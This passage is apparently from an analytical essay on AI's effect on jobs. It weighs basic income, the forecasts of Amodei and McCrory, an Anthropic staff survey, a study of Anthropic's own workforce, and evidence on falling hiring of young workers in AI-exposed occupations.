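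Paying $1,000 a month to roughly 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year. Governments raise much of their revenue from wages, which would be shrinking when the payments were needed, so the money would have to come from taxes on profits, wealth or computing. The owners of AI companies would then stand to lose the most from the policy, and they would also have the most money to spend opposing it.

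Edwards objects to basic income even if someone finds the money. Child care can cost $24,000 a year in the United States, and a payment of $10,000 or $20,000 wouldn't increase the supply of it or repair the health system. She suspects that technology executives like the idea because it buys workers off while leaving the executives' wealth and power intact. She would rather strengthen unions, tax corporations and large estates more heavily, and build a better unemployment system, with long-term help for people who need to retrain or move. The taxes would still work in the world Balwit imagines, but the other measures mostly help people find jobs or bargain within them, so they would do little where there are hardly any jobs.

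Conti worries that AI could weaken the power citizens have over their governments, which comes from governments needing them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI supplied the revenue and the soldiers, he writes, people "will become subjects". He compares this to the resource curse, the theory that oil wealth can keep a country from becoming democratic because its rulers don't depend on taxpayers. The comparison is alarming but incomplete, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. That suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal, so the timing of any settlement is important.

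Balwit lists political stability among the benefits of work, and calls work the best way so far of distributing wealth. She sets both aside to discuss happiness, but they are hard to separate from it. Much of the comfort of an income comes from being able to rely on it, and people whose living depended on the goodwill of a government or a few companies would have good reason to be anxious. The landed gentry, her model of happy idleness, did not have this worry because they owned the land that provided their income. A closer equivalent for everyone else would be owning a share of AI, which is a much bigger demand than a monthly payment.

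### Is AI behind the job losses so far?

Edwards doubts that AI explains much of young Americans' recent trouble finding work. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in spring 2022, and by her account the labour market peaked about three months later and has weakened since. When many people apply for each job, employers can demand more experience, which shuts out beginners. She thinks this would explain almost everything happening to young workers, with AI explaining "some of it for some of them". Companies that announce layoffs also have a reason to mention AI, because shareholders prefer that explanation to an admission that managers hired too many people during the pandemic.

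She believes AI is already destroying some jobs and creating others, and that nobody may ever be able to count either. Her confidence about the future comes largely from precedent. About 22.5 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the pandemic, and the labour market recovered in three years. But restaurants rehired because customers came back and still needed someone to cook and serve. The pandemic hadn't produced a cheaper substitute for waiters, whereas Balwit predicts one for knowledge workers.

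Newport reaches a similar view from interviews with several small business owners who use AI heavily. They mostly used it to make quick, rough software for tasks such as simplifying their paperwork. He concludes that AI is changing work more than removing it. Small firms are especially likely to show that result, because they have few specialists to replace and many chores that nobody had time for. A large company with hundreds of people doing the same task has much more to gain from cutting staff.

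Edwards's caution also limits what sceptics can claim. If AI mainly leads employers to leave posts unfilled, a lack of layoffs traceable to AI won't show that it has had no effect.

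## What AI company staff expect, and what employment records show

Balwit's essay gives one Anthropic employee's view. Her boss, chief executive Dario Amodei, has since made bolder forecasts. In 2026, more than a thousand of her colleagues told the company's researchers what they expect AI to do to their own jobs. Most of them, like Balwit, expect AI to improve very fast. Anthropic's economists have looked for AI's effects in US employment records and so far have found little except a drop in the hiring of young people.

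### Amodei's forecasts

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. His emphasis has since shifted several times, as Nick Lichtenberg recounted in Fortune in July 2026.

Balwit moved from claims about tasks to claims about jobs without justifying the step. Amodei's forecast is directly about jobs, and its numbers can be checked against official statistics. Its window runs from May 2026 to May 2030, ending a year after Balwit's five years. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so the fastest version of the forecast has already failed.

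In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned that it could create a lasting underclass. He thought "powerful AI" might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. He uses the term for AI that can do anything a person can do through a computer, better than the most capable people alive. This resembles Balwit's claim about remote workers but sets a higher bar. Like Balwit, he argues from scaling laws, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document, so his agreement adds little independent support to her forecast.

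By May he sounded more hopeful. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people will do the other 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. This depends on demand growing as Oks described, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. But when each worker produces ten times as much, customers must buy ten times as much to keep employment steady. If they buy five times as much, only half the workers are needed.

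In June he returned to the warning, saying that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He called for a basic income and for wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. The May and June statements could both be true if demand keeps up for some years and then falls behind, but a forecast that allows for both is hard to test. Sam Altman of OpenAI, by contrast, has moved from warning to reassurance.

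### The economist down the corridor

By contrast, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in a long essay on X in July 2026 that he did not see a significant effect of AI on the American labour market. There were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people, and the share of people of prime working age in jobs was near its highest in decades. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. His forecast runs to July 2027, two months after the end of the three years given in the first version of Balwit's essay.

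McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged". No occupation in the US Labor Department's database has all its tasks done by Claude, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors. He had said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude struggled most with the most complex tasks people gave it. This explanation accounts better for the survival of occupations than of individual jobs, since a bank with ten analysts might need only three for the work Claude can't do.

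Lichtenberg calls the essay a rebuttal of Amodei, but McCrory and Amodei contradict each other only about the near future. McCrory describes the present and looks one year ahead, while the period Amodei's forecast covers has more than three years left. McCrory also concedes that if AI starts to automate innovation itself, standard economic models allow for something like the outcome Amodei fears. McCrory's finding deserves some extra weight because it is awkward for Amodei, his employer's chief executive. Deep Ganguli, whose team at Anthropic studies Claude's effect on the labour market, has admitted that it is awkward to study a problem the company may be causing. "It feels like we might be speaking out of both sides of our mouths," he said in a TIME interview that Hvylya quotes.

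### What the staff expect

Balwit's expectations about AI are ordinary at Anthropic. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults in August. Ninety-one percent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public.

In the survey's best-known figures, staff thought on average that AI could do 75% of their own working hours by 2030, and employed Americans said 28%, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The question was about how much of people's current work AI would be able to do, so the 75% figure is not a forecast that three quarters of the staff will lose their jobs. Someone who answers 75% may expect to spend the freed hours on something else, as Amodei suggested in May.

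More than half of the staff in the sample expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers. The company had more than 3,500 employees by October, so fewer than four in ten are in the sample, and the people most impressed by AI may have been the most eager to answer. But the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

Experience with AI probably explains some of the rest. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of the public. Anthropic's employees have the newest models and write a lot of code, which AI does unusually well.

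Among both AI company staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Staff may well know more than the public about the next model, but nothing in the survey suggests that they think differently about what employers will do with it. When Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median employee's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, and the public's implied 5.4%. US growth is usually 2% or 3%, so 17.1% would require enormous changes in businesses where most of the staff have never worked.

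Some staff do share Balwit's long-term expectations for their own careers. An engineer in an earlier study by Anthropic was optimistic in the short term but thought AI would eventually "end up doing everything and make me and many others irrelevant".

### What happened at Balwit's own employer

Wilmers and colleagues had unusually good access for their study of Anthropic's workforce. They used employment records, AI usage logs, output counts, calendars, internal messaging patterns and interviewers' scorecards, and interviewed 17 employees.

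The six-to-one ratio of agent hours to employee hours depends heavily on how the researchers counted. 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, describes the method. The researchers counted only sessions that an employee had started, and they added up the hours of all agents running at once, so an engineer who runs ten agents for an hour produces ten agent hours. They left out waits of more than 30 minutes, which suggests that shorter waits count as work. They calculated employee hours by multiplying the headcount by 40 hours a week. The ratio therefore shows how much the company uses agents, but it doesn't mean that AI does six sevenths of the work.

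The output figures are more informative. Engineers committed, or saved, about five times as much code per person as in December 2025. To separate AI's effect from other changes, the researchers compared 192 engineers who had taken up agents with 74 who hadn't, following each person over time. The adopters' code output rose sharply after they began using agents. This method accounts for lasting differences between people and for changes that affected everyone in a given month, but not for the possibility that an engineer started using agents because a big coding project had just begun. The researchers acknowledge that adoption wasn't random.

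Checking the work didn't cancel out the gain, at least by the study's measures. Code written by agents was no more likely to need deleting or reversing than code the same people wrote by hand. But nobody could have read it all. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights the estimate that engineers and researchers would need 424 hours to read a week's output from their agents, and a week has only 168. Agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*. Hochstein objects that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. The objection is reasonable, because five times as many commits may not be worth five times as much.

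Balwit put copywriting among the first kinds of work to disappear, and in spring 2026 an Anthropic team that wrote short texts for the company's website began leaving the writing to AI. The team members kept their jobs and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. This was part of a pattern at Anthropic, where employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month than in 2025. A newspaper that automated its copywriting would probably have no growing department to move people into.

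The people who lost out were those the company didn't hire. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. Their share barely changed outside the technical departments. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had cut hiring because of AI. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explained the preference for experienced people: "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

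Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that these are shares of a company that tripled in size within a year. If the technical departments tripled too, then for every 100 technical employees at the start, 21 of them junior, there would be 300 at the end, 42 of them junior. Anthropic may therefore have twice as many junior technical staff as before, even though a beginner's chance of getting any particular opening has fallen steeply. In a company that wasn't growing, the same change in hiring would mean far fewer beginners.

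According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, outside researchers have questioned the study's motives and framing, given its release shortly before an expected stock market listing. A company about to sell shares gains from showing that a small staff can produce a lot, and Anthropic didn't release the raw data. The suspicion applies most to the productivity figures. The fall in junior hiring is less flattering to the company, and it fits what outsiders have found elsewhere.

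The bigger difficulty is generalising from Anthropic to other employers. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a "leading indicator" for the wider economy, but Anthropic makes the product, its staff mostly write code or work closely with people who do, and its revenue was rising fast. Hochstein argues that senior engineers start out as juniors, so an industry that stops training beginners will eventually run short of the experienced people it now prefers. Each company can save money by leaving the training to its competitors, and the problem would get worse if other companies followed Anthropic.

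There are early signs that others are following. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring. They also said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI, which fits Cowen's argument that institutions will slow the change. But Claude's customers are hardly typical employers, and only national data can show whether the pattern is widespread.

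### Measuring exposure across the economy

Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory built a measure for this purpose, which Anthropic published in March 2026. They call it observed exposure, and it estimates how much of an occupation's work people already use Claude to do. The calculation has several steps:

1. A US government database lists the tasks that make up about 800 occupations.
2. An earlier study by Eloundou and colleagues rated whether a language model could make each task at least twice as fast, alone or with extra software.
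3. A feasible task counts as covered if enough people use Claude for it at work.
4. Tasks that Claude carries out by itself get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half.
5. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

Suppose a clerk spends 50% of the week on data entry that Claude now does alone, 30% on letters that Claude helps with, and 20% on meetings. The clerk's job would score 50% plus half of 30%, or 65%.

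Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, and data entry workers reach 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, score zero. In computing and mathematical occupations as a whole, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. The researchers had never seen Claude approve repeat prescriptions, one of the tasks rated as feasible. The ranking looks much like Balwit's list of which work goes first and which lasts. The ranking's main weakness is that it counts only use of Claude, so an occupation that relies on ChatGPT could look less exposed than it is.

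The two economists then compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with an exposure score of zero, before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If AI were destroying jobs, unemployment should have risen more in the first group. The gap between the groups grew slightly, but the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero. McCrory's July update also found no relative worsening for the exposed group.

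The method can detect a difference of about one percentage point. If everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job, national unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%, which is within Amodei's range and would be impossible to miss. The method would also detect a white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, with unemployment in the exposed group rising from 3% to 6%. Neither has happened. But several hundred thousand people could lose their jobs without a noticeable change in the data, and the comparison would show no effect if AI raised unemployment equally in both groups.

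Employers increasingly give AI as their reason for layoffs. The firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 87,714 US job cuts attributed to AI in the first five months of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to Live in the Future. The rise is steep, but the total is still tiny compared with the roughly 160 million people working in the US. The count also depends on the reasons companies choose to give, and Edwards has explained why they might prefer to cite AI.

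High exposure to AI doesn't necessarily mean a job will be lost. Massenkoff and McCrory note that a well-known estimate once put about a quarter of American jobs at risk of moving abroad, but most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later. Heavy use of AI also doesn't always change much for the people using it. According to The Decoder, a study of 25,000 workers in Denmark found no measurable change in pay or hours. But a study of people who have jobs can't show whether other people missed out on being hired.

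### The missing young hires

Unemployment figures also detect that kind of loss poorly. A graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation for the survey to record, and one who stops looking for work and returns to university doesn't count as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore looked at how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. After ChatGPT's release, these young people entered highly exposed occupations at a rate that averaged 14% below its 2022 level, while their entry into unexposed ones held steady at about 2% a month. There was no such fall among workers over 25. The result was only just statistically significant, and some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or found different ones.

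Payroll records are consistent with this. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16%, mainly because employers were hiring fewer of them. Employment of their experienced colleagues remained stable, according to The Decoder. Payrolls measure such a fall better than surveys do, but they don't record why a company left a post empty. Some of the young people may also have found work in less exposed occupations instead of being unemployed.

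McCrory's July 2026 essay also reported that hiring of young workers into highly exposed jobs had softened over the previous year. If displacement begins this way, it is a problem for Balwit's hopeful argument. She expects joblessness to hurt less when nearly everyone shares it, but these young people are looking for a first job while most of their elders still have jobs.

The cause of the fall is less certain than the fall itself. Young Americans' entry into exposed occupations fell while their entry into unexposed ones held steady, which a general slump in hiring can't explain alone. Studies of this design can attribute only the difference between the two groups to AI, and some of that difference may have other causes. Edwards blames higher interest rates and pandemic over-hiring, which may have hit technology companies especially hard. Those companies employ many of the young programmers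 whose jobs rank as most exposed.
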